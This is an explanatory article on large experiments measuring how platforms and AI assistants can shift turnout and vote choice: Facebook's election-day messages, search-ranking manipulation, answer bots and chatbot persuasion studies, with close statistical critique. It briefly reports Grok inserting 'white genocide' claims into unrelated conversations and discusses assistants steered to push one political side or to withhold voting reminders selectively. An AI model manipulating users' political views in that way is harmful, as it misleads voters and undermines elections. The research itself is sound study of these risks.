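# What large experiments on voters show about the political power of AI assistants

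## How a platform's effect on voting is measured

AI assistants are general-purpose chatbots, such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, used for everyday tasks like drafting letters or planning trips. Some people also ask them about candidates, ballot measures and policies. A few companies control the training and instructions that shape the answers. Political scientists have begun to measure how much these assistants can change what people think, whom they vote for and whether they vote. They want to know how far one company's assistant could move an election if it answered questions from a large share of voters.

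Experiments on AI assistants in ordinary use are few and recent. Most of what researchers know comes from survey experiments, in which paid participants discuss a set topic with a chatbot. More evidence comes from large experiments on Facebook, search engines and social media feeds, which also put one company's choices in front of millions of people. In one of these, *A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization*, Bond, Fariss and colleagues measured turnout by matching 6.3 million Facebook users to public voter files after the 2010 US congressional elections. Researchers can use the same methods to study assistants, but the older results do not transfer directly because an assistant, unlike a news feed, answers questions and argues back.

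A platform can change an election result through mobilization, which gets people to vote who would otherwise have stayed home, or through persuasion, which changes what people think or whom they vote for. Evidence about one is poor evidence about the other. In *What Election Campaigns Need to Learn to Persuade Voters*, Kalla and Broockman drew on 49 field experiments (experiments on people going about their ordinary lives) with real campaigns. They estimated that campaign contact has essentially no direct effect on which candidate people choose in general elections, but they reported rigorous evidence that campaigns can raise turnout, even in highly competitive races. Persuasion worked better where no party label guided the choice, as in primaries and ballot measures.

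A company could tilt its assistant on purpose or by accident. In May 2025 Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) cites the episode to illustrate the fear that a company could steer its users by editing the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's first message. A lean is any consistent tilt of an assistant's answers toward one political side, whether or not anyone intended it. An unintended lean might come from the text the model learned from. The effect on votes is calculated the same way in both cases, but a deliberate effort can target a particular state and week, while an unintended lean reaches whoever happens to ask.

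### Random assignment and its margin of error

People who discuss politics with a chatbot probably follow the news more and vote more often than people who never do, so in a simple comparison of the two groups, differences that existed beforehand would look like effects of the chatbot. Random assignment removes this problem by letting chance decide who gets the altered version of a platform and who gets the ordinary one (the control group). With enough people, the two groups will be alike on average in everything else, including things nobody thought to measure, so any later gap in their votes beyond what chance would produce must come from the alteration. Kalla and Broockman compare the procedure to a drug trial in which some patients get a sugar pill.

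Chance still leaves some difference between the groups. The standard error measures how much an estimate would typically differ from the true effect across many repetitions of the experiment. An estimate plus or minus about two standard errors gives a 95% confidence interval. A range calculated this way would contain the true effect in roughly 95 of 100 repetitions. An experimenter needs about four times as many people to halve the standard error.

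Null results need to be read alongside their margin of error. Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) randomized Facebook and Instagram advertising across Florida ZIP codes in the 2018 midterms, and estimated that the ads changed the Democratic vote share by −0.04 percentage points. The standard error was 0.85 points, which gives a 95% confidence interval from about −1.7 to +1.6. The experiment therefore rules out an effect the size of a landslide, but the data are consistent with a one-point effect in either direction, which could decide a close race.

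### The assignment effect and the effect on the exposed

Not everyone assigned to an altered platform in an experiment will see the political content on it. Suppose 2,000 people use the same assistant and all of them vote. For 1,000 of them, chosen at random, the assistant argues for candidate A whenever an election comes up. The other 1,000, the control group, get the normal version. Only half of the treated group ever mention an election, so 500 people see the argument. In the control group, 400 people vote for A and 600 for B. In the treated group, 420 vote for A and 580 for B.

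The assignment effect, or intent-to-treat effect, is the average effect on everyone assigned, whether or not they saw the content. Here it is 20 extra votes among 1,000 people, or 2 percentage points. The 500 people who never brought up an election had nothing to react to, so all 20 votes must have come from the other 500. The effect on the exposed, which statisticians call the complier average causal effect, is therefore 20 in 500, or 4 points. In general, it equals the assignment effect divided by the share of people who saw the content because of their assignment.

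It is tempting to skip the division and compare the 500 exposed users with everybody else. That brings back the original problem, since those 500 selected themselves by asking about politics. The division avoids this, at the price of some assumptions, which EGAP's *10 Things You Need to Know About the Local Average Treatment Effect*, a methods guide from a network of researchers who run field experiments, sets out:

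- Assignment alone must change nothing for people who never meet the content. That would fail if the altered instructions also made the assistant worse at ordinary tasks and annoyed its users, or if exposed users passed the argument on to friends.
- Nobody may meet the content only because the experimenter put them in the control group.

Even then the answer describes only the people whom assignment actually exposed. It may not hold for someone who would never raise politics unprompted.

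Dividing the assignment effect by the increase in exposure does not strengthen the evidence, because the standard error grows in proportion to the estimate. Velez and colleagues found an assignment effect of 0.034 standard deviations (SDs, a measure of how widely answers spread), with a standard error of 0.018. Assignment raised the share of people who encountered the argument by 51 percentage points, so the effect on those exposed was 0.068 SD, with a standard error of 0.035. Both numbers roughly doubled, so the result stayed just as close to the threshold of statistical significance.

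Economists sometimes go one step further. DellaVigna and Gentzkow (2010), in *Persuasion*, compare studies by their persuasion rate, which also takes account of how many people were still open to changing their behaviour:

persuasion rate = 100 × (y_T − y_C) / (e_T − e_C) × 1 / (1 − y_0)

Here y is the share of the treated or control group who take the action being measured, e is the share who receive the message, and y_0 is the share who would have acted without any message. One of the studies they tabulate tested door-to-door canvassing in New Haven in 1998. Turnout was 47.2% among voters assigned to a visit and 44.8% among the rest, an assignment effect of 2.4 points. Canvassers reached only 27.9% of their list, so the effect on those they reached was about 8.6 points. Since nearly 45% would have voted anyway, the persuasion rate was 15.6%. All three figures describe the same experiment,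 so a reader who sees one in a headline needs to know which it is.

### From an effect to a margin

The step from an experiment to an election is a multiplication:

change in vote share = reach × exposure × effect per exposed voter

Reach is the share of voters who use the platform, and exposure is the share of those users who see the political content. Suppose the invented assistant reaches 40% of an electorate of one million, half of its users see the argument, and the effect on them is 4 percentage points. Then 400,000 voters use it, 200,000 see the argument, and 8,000, or 0.8% of the electorate, change their vote.

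The assignment effect gives the same answer in fewer steps, since 40% times 2 points is also 0.8 points. Multiplying the 2 points by exposure as well would wrongly halve the estimate to 0.4 points, because the assignment effect already averages in the users who saw nothing. The longer calculation is useful when exposure in the real world would differ from exposure in the experiment, which it usually would. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, stress that a voter must receive a message before they can accept it. Survey experiments assume that voters receive the message.

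Chen and colleagues also work through a calculation for video advertising. In their survey experiment, a persuasive video raised support for an immigration policy by about 5 points a month later. To guess how much of that effect would remain outside a survey, they asked 12 academics and campaign practitioners about YouTube ads that viewers cannot skip. The median answer was 14%, and the answers ranged from 1% to 60%. They used the lowest, which reduces the effect to 0.05 points, and multiplied that effect by the 42 million people a month-long campaign might reach, to get 21,000 votes. The median answer would give 294,000 votes, and the highest 1.26 million. Reach is easy enough to look up, but estimates of this kind differ on the effect per exposed voter outside a survey.

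The next step is to convert votes into a margin, the gap between two candidates. Kalla and Broockman point out that turning out a new supporter gains a campaign at most one vote, while persuading someone can gain it two, because the opponent loses a vote. In the invented electorate, 8,000 people who switch from B to A move the gap by 16,000 votes, or 1.6 percentage points. If the 8,000 were instead supporters of A who would otherwise have stayed home, the gap would move by only 8,000 votes.

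### Close races and effects that cancel

A shift of that size does not change the result of most contests. Bond and colleagues show that small effects can still matter with the example of Florida, which decided the 2000 US presidential election. The Federal Election Commission's *2000 Presidential General Election Results* gives the official count as 2,912,790 votes for George W. Bush and 2,912,253 for Al Gore out of 5,963,110, a gap of 537 votes, or 0.009% of the total. Gore would have won the state if 269 Bush voters had switched to him, or if 538 more of his supporters had voted. A platform that reached 40% of Florida's voters and exposed half of its users would have needed to change the mind of about one exposed voter in 4,400 to produce those 269 switches. No experiment yet run on voters could detect an effect that small.

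In Texas the same year, Bush led by 1,365,893 votes. A shift of 0.8 points from Bush to Gore would have cut that lead by about 103,000. The same shift in every state would have flipped only Florida and New Hampshire. An equal shift toward Bush would have flipped Iowa, New Mexico, Oregon and Wisconsin. The political power of a small effect therefore depends heavily on which states it occurs in and how close the races there are, which nobody can know exactly in advance.

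The effect also depends on direction. If an assistant persuades 5,000 people to switch to A and 3,000 others to switch to B, 8,000 people have changed their minds, but A's net gain is 2,000 switches. Votes gained through mobilization can partly cancel out in the same way. A reminder that brings out 8,000 extra voters who split 55 to 45 widens the gap by 800 votes, but it could widen the gap by up to 8,000 if it went only to one side's supporters.

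The design of some experiments obscures the net effect on a vote. In the experiment by Velez and colleagues, the chatbot argued against each participant's existing view of universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone, and the researchers counted movement toward the chatbot's side as positive. That is a sensible way to measure persuasive force, but in a referendum, the changes among supporters and opponents would have at least partly offset one another. An assistant with a consistent lean would push everyone the same way, so for an election the direction of the push matters as much as its strength.

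### Units that do not convert

The product above is valid only if the effect is measured in percentage points of votes. Many experiments instead report effects in standard deviations or points on a rating scale, and there is no fixed way to convert between these units.

One message may have a larger effect on voters' ratings than another, measured in standard deviations (SD), and still change fewer votes. Suppose voters rate a candidate from 0 to 100 and vote for the candidate if the rating is above 50. A message that raises every rating by 2 points wins over only the people whose ratings were between 48 and 50. The candidate gains 10 percentage points of the vote if one voter in ten was in that range, but only half a point if one in 200 was. The same 2 points equal 0.07 SD if ratings are widely spread, with an SD of 30, and 0.2 SD if they are close together, with an SD of 10.

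Coppock, Hill and Vavreck tested 49 presidential campaign ads from 2016 on 34,000 people in *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context*. On average, the ads moved a candidate's favourability by 0.049 points on a five-point scale, which was statistically significant. They moved vote choice by an average of 0.7 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.7, which was not statistically significant. Velez and colleagues report that a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued its case moved opinion by 0.36 standard deviations. This equalled 0.49 points on their five-point scale, and 21 percentage points when they reduced one question to support or no support.

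Those 21 points come from answers people gave, minutes after the conversation, to a question about a policy that few politicians had campaigned on, not from votes for a candidate. The 21,000 votes that Chen and colleagues computed also treat a change in support for one immigration policy as a change in votes. That assumption is generous, because field experiments find that campaign contact barely changes whether people vote for a Republican or a Democrat.

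## Facebook's election-day message, 2010 and 2012

American states keep public records of who voted, though not of whom they voted for, so researchers can check whether an experiment affected actual turnout. On 2 November 2010, the day of the congressional elections, political scientists and Facebook employees tested a reminder to vote on every adult in the United States who opened the site, and used those records to measure its effect.

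Facebook randomly split these users into three groups. The largest, 60,055,176 people, saw a box at the top of the News Feed, the stream of friends' posts on the home page. The box contained a reminder that it was Election Day, a link for finding a polling place, a count of users who had reported voting, a button reading "I Voted", and the profile pictures of up to six friends who had clicked the button. A second group of 611,044 people saw the same box without the friends' pictures, and the remaining 613,096 saw no box.

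The researchers could count votes only for users they found in the voter records. They bought or requested files from 13 states that listed full birth dates and charged little. Facebook did not want anyone to link a named user to a voting history, so *Yahtzee* (Jones, Bond and colleagues, 2013) used an indirect method. The researchers turned each voter's name and birth date into a code, used the codes to sort voters into random groups of about five, and gave Facebook only the number in each group who had voted. Facebook sorted its users with the same codes. After dozens of rounds with fresh groups, people who had voted stood out because their groups contained slightly more voters than expected by chance. The method matched 6,338,882 users, about one in three of those tried, and classified roughly 95% of people correctly. Errors at that rate make a measured effect about a tenth too small.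 Young users were the hardest to match, probably because fewer of them had registered to vote.

### Effects on people who saw the message

Seeing friends' faces made people more likely to click. In the group that saw them, 20.04% pressed "I Voted", compared with 17.96% of those who saw the plain message, and the share who looked up a polling place was 0.26 percentage points higher. But clicks are only a rough measure of voting. *Essays in American Political Behavior* (Bond, 2013) compared clicks with voter records and found that about 13% of the matched users who clicked had not voted, and half of those who had voted never clicked.

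Bond and colleagues estimated that the message with faces raised turnout by 0.39 percentage points compared with no message (standard error 0.17). The plain message had an estimated effect of 0.00 points (standard error 0.28). The estimated effect of the message with faces was also 0.39 points when compared directly with the plain message.

The standard error of 0.17 looks slightly too small. About half of all matched users voted, and if users in every group were equally likely to match, about 63,000 of them were in the control group. The turnout estimate for a group of that size has a standard error of 0.20 points, so a simple comparison with the control group cannot have a smaller one. Comparing two groups of that size gives a standard error of 0.28, the figure for the plain message. In his dissertation, Bond gives 0.19 for the message with faces. With a standard error of 0.20, the 95%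 confidence interval runs from about zero to 0.8 points, so the experiment's best-known result is only just distinguishable from chance.

The evidence that the plain message had no effect is even weaker. The confidence interval for its effect runs from −0.55 to +0.55 points, so the effect could be larger than the one estimated for the faces. The direct comparison of the two messages is better evidence that the faces mattered, but it depends on another small group and its standard error has the same problem.

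Press coverage often quotes the total number of votes. Multiplying 0.39 points by the 60 million people who saw the faces gives about 234,000, yet Bond and colleagues report only 60,000 votes from people who saw the message themselves. The replication by Jones, Bond and colleagues (2017), in *Social influence and political mobilization*, explains how the team calculated such totals. They counted only matched users, and then scaled up because the 13 states held about 40% of the country's registered voters:

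0.0039 × 6.2 million matched users who saw the faces ÷ 0.40 ≈ 60,000

The 60,000 estimate counts only about 15.5 million of the 60 million people and assumes the message had no effect on the rest. Many of the rest were not registered and could not have voted, because most states had closed registration before Election Day. Others had registered but used a nickname on Facebook, and the message may have led some of them to vote. So if the 0.39-point effect is right, 60,000 is probably too low and 234,000 too high. The uncertainty in the 0.39 matters more. Even with the smaller standard error, the 60,000 could be anywhere from about 9,000 to 110,000.

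### Effects on their friends

Most of the 340,000 votes in the headlines came from people whose friends had seen the message. Bond and colleagues counted a friendship as close if it ranked in the 80th percentile or higher for how often the two people interacted on the site. The average user had 149 Facebook friends, about 10 of them close. For each close friend who received the message with faces, a user's own turnout rose by an estimated 0.224 points. Other friends had no detectable effect on voting. Over all of a user's close friends, the increase came to 1.8 points, or about 280,000 votes by the same scaling as before.

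To test whether chance could produce such a number, the researchers kept the friendship network fixed, reshuffled who had received which message, and recalculated the effect many times. In 95% of the shuffles, the effect fell between −1.3 and +1.2 points. The estimate of 1.8 lies outside that range, but an error of similar size around it would allow anything from roughly 90,000 to 480,000 votes.

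The reshuffling is also flawed because it assumes that the message had no effect on anyone, including the people who saw it, and Bond and colleagues had just reported that it did affect them. Athey, Eckles and Imbens (2015), in *Exact P-values for Network Interference*, showed that the resulting significance levels are not generally valid. In simple cases, a test meant to raise a false alarm 5% of the time can do so 20% of the time. Taylor and Eckles (2017), in *Randomized experiments to detect and estimate social influence in networks*, made the same objection. The distortion disappears when the direct effect is zero, so it may be slight for an effect of 0.39 points, but neither team measured it in the Facebook data. The definition of a close friend adds some doubt too, because Bond and colleagues call their cut-off arbitrary and it falls at the level of interaction where the effect on turnout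 first appears.

An effect this large is hard to explain if it spread only through the people whom the message persuaded to vote, about four per thousand users. Each would have had to raise every close friend's chance of voting by 57 percentage points (0.224 divided by 0.39), whereas Bond estimates elsewhere in his dissertation that a friend's voting makes a person about 7% more likely to vote. Most of the spread would therefore have to come from people who were going to vote anyway, saw the box, and then clicked the button or talked about the election.

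*Causal Spillover Effects Using Instrumental Variables* (2020) reanalyses an experiment by Foos and de Rooij on 5,190 two-voter households, in which campaigners telephoned one randomly chosen member of some households. Turnout rose by about 7 points among those who took the call and by about 10 points among the people they lived with. This makes it plausible that an indirect effect can exceed a direct one. However, a phone call at home starts more conversations than a message on Facebook.

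### The 2012 replication

In 2010, anyone who saw the box could also see stories in the News Feed about friends who had clicked the button, so the researchers could not tell which of the two had worked. Facebook tested the two separately on the day of the 2012 presidential election. It assigned 96% of users to get both the box, now called a banner, and the stories. Another 2% could get only the banner, 1% only the stories, and 1% neither. The researchers matched 15,060,897 users to voter records in the same 13 states.

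Some users in the banner group also got a phone notification, which prompted a number of them to open Facebook, so the people who logged in were no longer comparable across groups. Jones and colleagues avoided this problem by analysing everyone they had matched, including the third who did not log in that day. Their result is therefore the effect of being assigned to the banner group, whether or not a person logged in.

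Turnout was 74.08% among people assigned to both treatments and 73.91% among those assigned to neither, a difference of 0.17 points that was not statistically significant. Adjusting for whether each person had voted in 2010, which reduces noise, raised the estimate to 0.24 points, with a confidence interval from 0.03 to 0.44. Dividing that estimate by the share of people who logged in gives an effect of 0.35 points among those who did, close to the 0.39 points estimated in 2010. The separate estimates for the banner (0.12 points) and the stories (0.10 points) could both be due to chance.

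Neither year's result is strong evidence on its own, but the two are consistent. Their average, weighted toward the more precise estimate, is about 0.37 percentage points, with a standard error of about 0.12, so the reminder probably raised turnout slightly among people who opened Facebook.

Eckles, a co-author of both criticisms of the earlier test, also worked on the replication. This time the researchers accounted for the message each user had received when estimating the effect of friends' messages. They also defined close friends more strictly, which left about five per user. A review, *Spillover Effects in Experimental Data* (2020), credits them with correcting the 2010 analysis by accounting for each user's own message. Each close friend who got the banner raised a user's turnout by about 0.10 points, less than half the earlier figure. The stories about friends had no detectable effect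 of this kind. Jones and colleagues estimate that the experiment added 90,000 votes directly and 180,000 through friends.

Facebook employees co-wrote both papers, and outsiders cannot repeat the experiments without the company's cooperation. Epstein, Newland and colleagues (2026) say in *The Platform Messaging Effect (PME)* that they know of no independent replication. They built an imitation of Facebook and had 534 Americans scroll through 30 posts, adding three reminders to vote for half of the participants. The reminders raised stated intentions to vote by more than 40% under some conditions. Participants were answering about an unnamed special election, minutes after seeing a pop-up that addressed them by name and mentioned a recent disaster in their state. Nobody had to vote, so the figure cannot be compared with a change of 0.39 points in real turnout.

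Facebook also tested a change to the feed in 2012. The journalist Micah Sifry reported in Mother Jones in 2014 that, for three months before the election, the company moved news stories shared by friends to the top of 1.9 million users' feeds. According to talks by a Facebook data scientist, the share of users who said they had voted rose from 64% to more than 67%. That effect would be much larger than the reminder's, but the figures are self-reported. People who have just read more political news may be more likely to answer such a survey or to say they voted.

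### Why friends might matter

Bond attributes the effect of the faces to a social norm. People are more likely to vote if they see that people they know are voting, and if they expect those people to find out whether they did. He compares the box with postcards that the political scientists Gerber, Green and Larimer had sent to voters. The most effective postcard listed the voting records of the recipient and their neighbours, and promised an updated list after the election. Facebook applied much gentler pressure, since it named only friends who had said they voted.

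Another explanation, which Bond also mentions for the clicks, is that familiar faces catch the eye, so more people may simply have noticed the reminder. The experiment cannot separate the two explanations because no group saw equally eye-catching faces that had nothing to do with voting.

Messages that friends write themselves seem to work better than anything Facebook tried. *A Digital Field Experiment Reveals Large Effects* describes an app called Outvote, which people used to text their friends about voting. On longer lists of friends, the app randomly skipped about one in 20 names, which created a control group. The researchers found large effects on turnout among those who got a text. The senders chose which friends to list, so the effect may be smaller for people nobody thought to contact.

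### Digital gerrymandering

Facebook chose at random who would not see its reminder. In a 2014 New Republic article, *Facebook Could Decide an Election Without Anyone Ever Finding Out*, the Harvard law professor Jonathan Zittrain asked what would happen if it chose them by their politics instead. He imagined Mark Zuckerberg favouring one candidate, guessing people's party from the pages they had "liked", and leaving the reminder out of the feeds of those likely to vote for the other side. Zittrain called this digital gerrymandering, a term he applied whenever a site distributes information to serve its own ideological agenda.

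Zittrain thought selective voting reminders would be hard to detect. Users who got no reminder would have the most reason to complain, but they might never learn that others had received one. A personalised feed has no standard version to compare it with, and the companies' terms already let them arrange it as they like. He nevertheless opposed a ban, because American law protects a company's choice of what to show. He proposed that companies volunteer to become "information fiduciaries", with duties like those of a doctor or lawyer, in return for tax breaks or legal immunities. They would keep records of how they used personal data and give up any personalisation that served their own political goals.

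A company could realistically know its users' politics, as the scheme requires. Bond estimated the ideology of 6.2 million Facebook users from the political pages they had liked, and the estimates agreed well with the views that some users stated on their profiles. Fewer than 1% of users stated any, so a company would have to rely on similar estimates for nearly everyone.

It also requires the reminder to work on the chosen side's supporters, and the evidence for that is much weaker. Bond had too little data to estimate effects on turnout for any subgroup. If supporters responded like the average matched user, reminding a million of them would add about 3,900 votes, though the confidence interval runs from almost zero to nearly 8,000. Zittrain had a larger effect in mind, writing that the 2010 message mobilized 60,000 people directly and then caused "an additional 340,000 votes". But 340,000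 was the total, and most of it was the uncertain effect on friends. Some of those friends would support the other candidate, and the company could not stop them from hearing about the election.

There is little evidence that any company has done this. Zittrain presented it as a danger to prevent, and told WBUR (2014) that he would rather act too early than too late. After Facebook employees raised the question of preventing a Trump presidency, a commentary in Common Dreams (2016) called the company's power a serious concern but noted no evidence that it planned to use it. An earlier paper from Epstein's group, *What would happen if twitter sent consequential messages*, includes two screenshots of Google's home page from 27 October 2020, one with a reminder to vote and one without. They show that two people could see different pages on the same day. Showing that the difference depended on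 users' politics would require many such screenshots from users whose views were known, and would require ruling out location, device and time as explanations.

A reminder sent to everyone can still favour one party if more of the platform's users support that party. *Experiments in Social Media* (2019) argues that the 2010 message probably helped Democrats in Vermont, where some state legislative races are very close, because Facebook was most popular with young women. Vermont was not among the 13 states with matched records, so nobody has tested this. The argument also assumes that all users respond alike. In Bond's data, the faces increased clicks on "I Voted" nearly four times as much among people over 50 as among those aged 18 to 24. If votes followed the same pattern, Republicans might have gained instead.

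Partisan content can affect the two sides' turnout differently even when both receive it. *A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment* (Aggarwal, Allen and colleagues, 2023) tested $8.9 million of social media advertising against Donald Trump and for Joe Biden over eight months in 2020. Average turnout did not change, but voting rose by 0.4 points (standard error 0.2) among people who leaned towards Biden, and the estimate for those who leaned towards Trump was a decrease. The rise among Biden leaners was about as large as the effect of showing people their friends' faces on Facebook for one day.

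### Reminders from an assistant

An AI assistant can remind people to vote, as the election banners on some assistants already do, but it can't show them their friends' faces. The closest comparison in the Facebook experiments is the plain message of 2010, which had an estimated effect of zero, with an interval of about half a point either way. An assistant can also tell users which documents to bring, when the polls close and how to register in time. But the people who ask are likely to be interested in voting already, and the Facebook results give no estimate for this kind of help.

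The effect on friends might partly carry over to AI assistants. In 2012 it came from friends who had seen the banner, and stories in the feed had no measurable additional effect. This suggests that people passed the reminder on in their own conversations, and users of an assistant could do the same. An assistant could also offer to draft a text to a friend who might forget to vote, which would resemble what Outvote tested more than anything Facebook did.

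Zittrain's worry about concealment applies more strongly to AI assistants. People tell an assistant about their work, families and opinions, which may reveal their politics better than a list of liked pages. Their conversations are also private and differ between users, so someone who got no reminder would find it even harder than a Facebook user in 2010 to notice that others had received one.

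## Search results reordered to favour a candidate

Facebook's message tried to get people to vote, but a search engine could influence whom they vote for just by changing the order of its results. Robert Epstein, a psychologist who runs a nonprofit research institute in California, and his colleague Ronald Robertson named this the search engine manipulation effect. They measured it in five experiments with 4,556 undecided voters, reported in *The search engine manipulation effect (SEME) and its possible impact* (2015).

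### Five experiments with a mock search engine

Participants first read short biographies of the candidates, rated each candidate and said whom they would vote for. They then had up to 15 minutes to research the candidates on Kadoodle, an imitation of Google that offered 30 real search results linked to copies of real web pages. Each group got the same results in a different order. One group saw the pages most favourable to candidate A at the top and those most favourable to candidate B at the bottom. A second group saw the reverse, and a control group saw an order that favoured neither. Afterwards everyone answered the same questions again.

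The first four experiments used American participants and the 2010 Australian election between Julia Gillard and Tony Abbott. Hardly any participants knew the candidates, so they were probably undecided. The fifth took place during India's 2014 national election, with voters from across the country who had not yet voted. Each saw search results ordered to favour Rahul Gandhi, Arvind Kejriwal or Narendra Modi, and there was no control group.

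The researchers also tried to hide the bias. In the second experiment, they swapped the fourth result with the 27th, so that the first page included one link favouring the other candidate. In the third and fourth experiments, they instead swapped the third result with the 28th. To find out who had noticed the bias, they asked participants whether anything about the rankings had bothered them, and searched the comments for words suggesting bias. They acknowledge that, because the question was vague, they probably missed some people who had noticed.

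The counts below cover only people who saw a biased order.

| Experiment | Participants | Chose the favoured candidate before and after | Change in percentage points | Rise in supporters | Noticed the bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. San Diego, no disguise | 102 | 31 → 46 of 68 | 22.1 | 48.4% | 25% |
| 2. San Diego, fourth result swapped | 102 | 30 → 49 of 68 | 27.9 | 63.3% | 15% |
| 3. San Diego, third result swapped | 102 | 30 → 41 of 68 | 16.2 | 36.7% | 0% |
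| 4. United States, online | 2,100 | 701 → 961 of 1,400 | 18.6 | 37.1% | 8.6% |
| 5. India, during the election | 2,150 | 728 → 805 of 2,150 | 3.6 | 10.6% | 0.5% |

The fourth experiment gives the best estimate for people who know nothing about the candidates. Its control group moved 6.3 points towards Gillard after reading a balanced list, so the pages themselves helped her a little. Compared with that group, the biased order helped both candidates about equally, moving people 18.3 points towards Gillard when it favoured her and 18.9 towards Abbott when it favoured him.

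In India the change was a fifth as large. Participants there knew the candidates well, rating their familiarity between 7.7 and 8.5 out of 10, compared with 1.9 in the fourth experiment. They were also in the middle of a real campaign, and 58% had chosen Modi before they searched. Among the Americans, the number of people supporting the favoured candidate also rose less for those who knew more about the Australian candidates (19.3%) than for those who knew little (38.7%).

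In *America's Digital Shield*, written testimony for a hearing in Texas, Epstein (2024) attributes the effect to habit. Most searches are for simple facts, and the right answer is nearly always at the top, so people learn to trust the top results even when a question has no right answer. In one of his experiments, a biased order influenced participants less after they had seen the answers to simple questions at random places in the list.

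### What a 39% shift means

The headline numbers are those in the "rise in supporters" column, which Epstein and Robertson call vote manipulation power (VMP):

VMP = (x′ − x) / x

Here x is the number of people in the biased groups who chose the favoured candidate before searching, and x′ is the number afterwards. If 100 undecided voters start out evenly divided, a VMP of 39% means that about 20 of them, not 39, switch to the favoured candidate, who goes from 50 votes to about 70.

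*The Multiple Platforms Effect (MPE)* (2025), a later paper in Epstein's series, describes the 2015 results as shifting the preferences of "between 20% and 80% of undecided voters", but in the fourth experiment the net change was 18.6% of the people who saw a biased order.

In *Watching the watchers*, an article for the research group AlgorithmWatch, the computer scientist Katharina Zweig objects to the measure itself because it adds together the gains of candidates who could not both benefit from the same manipulation. She prefers to count the share of all voters who moved, which was between 2% and 4% in India, depending on the candidate. That share better describes how many people changed their minds. But each switched vote moves the margin by two, so when two candidates start level, the VMP gives the resulting gap between them. In the example, 70 votes to 30 is a gap of 40 points.

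The two figures newspapers quote most often, 20% and 80%, are less well supported than those in the table. In India, 133 people switched to the favoured candidate and 56 switched away. Epstein and Robertson also calculated a result without the 56, because a company could identify such people and leave them out of the manipulation. Excluding them raises the vote manipulation power (VMP) from 10.6% to 19.8%. But some people switch in each direction whatever they read, so excluding those who switched away would produce an apparent effect even if the list were balanced.

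The 80% figure is for moderate Republicans in the fourth experiment, who were one of many subgroups the researchers examined. The reported confidence interval, 62.5% to 97.5%, implies that about 20 of them chose the favoured candidate initially and about 36 did afterwards. By the same calculation, the highest figure in India, 72.7% among unemployed men from Kerala, reflects a rise from 11 people to 19. Anyone who checks enough small groups will find a few with very large changes by chance.

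### The margin a biased ranking could overturn

Epstein and Robertson turn their measure into an estimate for a whole election with two candidates:

W = i × u × VMP

W is the largest winning margin that biased rankings could overturn, i is the share of voters with internet access, and u is the share of those voters who are undecided. In the paper's example, 80% of voters are online, 10% of those are undecided, and the VMP is 25%. An electorate of one million would then have 80,000 undecided voters online, with 40,000 leaning each way. Increasing one side's support by 25% moves 10,000 voters from the other side, which changes the gap by 20,000 votes, or 2% of the electorate.

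The arithmetic is sound, but the formula assumes that every undecided voter with internet access looks up the candidates and sees the biased results. If only half of them did, W would be half as large. *Can Search Results Swing an Election?*, a commentary by the think tank Brookings, objects to this assumption and adds that the formula also assumes an equally strong effect on every undecided voter.

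The result also depends heavily on which experiment the VMP comes from. Epstein and Robertson argue that a company that optimised and targeted its rankings could easily reach a VMP of 20% in a real election. If 60% of voters were online and 10% of those were undecided, that would overturn a margin of 1.2%. With the 3.6-point change measured in India, about 0.2% of the electorate would switch. If every switcher came from the main rival, the gap between the candidates would move by 0.43 points at most. That maximum would still exceed the 0.24% margin they give for the 2010 Australian election.

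### Warnings and alternating results

For *Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)* (2017), Epstein, Robertson and two colleagues repeated the fourth experiment in April and May 2015, using the British election that was about to take place. They recruited 3,600 people in 39 countries, 86% of them in the United States, and asked them to choose between David Cameron and Ed Miliband. Among participants who received no warning, the VMP was 39.0%, close to the earlier 37.1%.

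A second set of participants saw a banner at the top of the page naming the candidate the results favoured, which reduced the VMP to 22.1%. A third set saw the banner and a label beside each result showing which candidate it favoured, which reduced the VMP to 13.8%. The net change fell from 19 percentage points with no warning to 11 with the banner and 6.5 with both. People who saw the labels clicked on more of the lower results, which may be why the labels helped.

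Only alternating the results, one for Cameron and then one for Miliband, removed the effect. People still changed their votes after reading about the candidates. Of the 400 people who saw the alternating list without a warning, 23% switched (52 to Miliband and 39 to Cameron), compared with 26% in the biased groups. The biased order sent most of the changes in one direction.

Without a warning, people who noticed the bias moved further towards the favoured candidate than people who did not, with a VMP of 67.9% against 36.8%. Epstein and colleagues suggest that people take a one-sided list as a sign that the candidate must be good. But participants were not randomly assigned to notice the bias, so those who did may have differed in other ways, for example by reading more carefully. When a banner warned of the bias, those who noticed it moved less than those who did not.

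A company that biased its results on purpose would not add the warning itself, so the researchers propose a browser extension that detects bias and displays the warning. The extension would need a reliable way to judge which candidate each page favours. In the experiment, four people rated every page beforehand.

### One answer instead of a list

The experiments closest to testing an AI assistant replaced the list of links with a single answer. *The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)* (Epstein, Lee and colleagues, 2022) began by testing answer boxes, the short replies that Google displays above its links. In the first of three experiments, 421 Americans saw biased search results, and about half of them also saw an answer box that favoured the same candidate. The VMP was 48.7% with the box and 44.1% without it, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

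In the second experiment, with 177 people, the links alternated between the candidates and only the box was biased. The box stated outright that one candidate was better, and produced a VMP of 38.6%. People's votes changed significantly, but their ratings of how much they liked and trusted the candidates did not. Perhaps they simply accepted a recommendation about an election in which they had no stake.

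The third study used Dyslexa, an imitation of Amazon's voice assistant Alexa, with 1,138 Americans and the candidates from Australia's 2019 election. Participants picked questions from a list of ten and heard a scripted answer to each. Hearing one answer produced a VMP of 43.8%, which would turn an even split into 72 votes to 28. Hearing four produced 59.5%, and hearing six produced 65.8%. When one of the six answers favoured the other candidate, the VMP fell to 50.0%, but the share of people who noticed the bias fell from 40.7% to 7.1%.

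The shift after six one-sided answers is larger than the overall result of any search experiment described above, but the answers gave people an unusually strong reason to switch. One said that a candidate wanted closer ties with the United States, while his opponent wanted more trade with Russia and China. Participants assigned to the other side heard the same claims with the names swapped, so the answers cannot have been accurate for both groups. Americans who had never heard of either candidate had no way to tell whether an answer was true. A voter asking about candidates in their own country would often know enough to doubt it.

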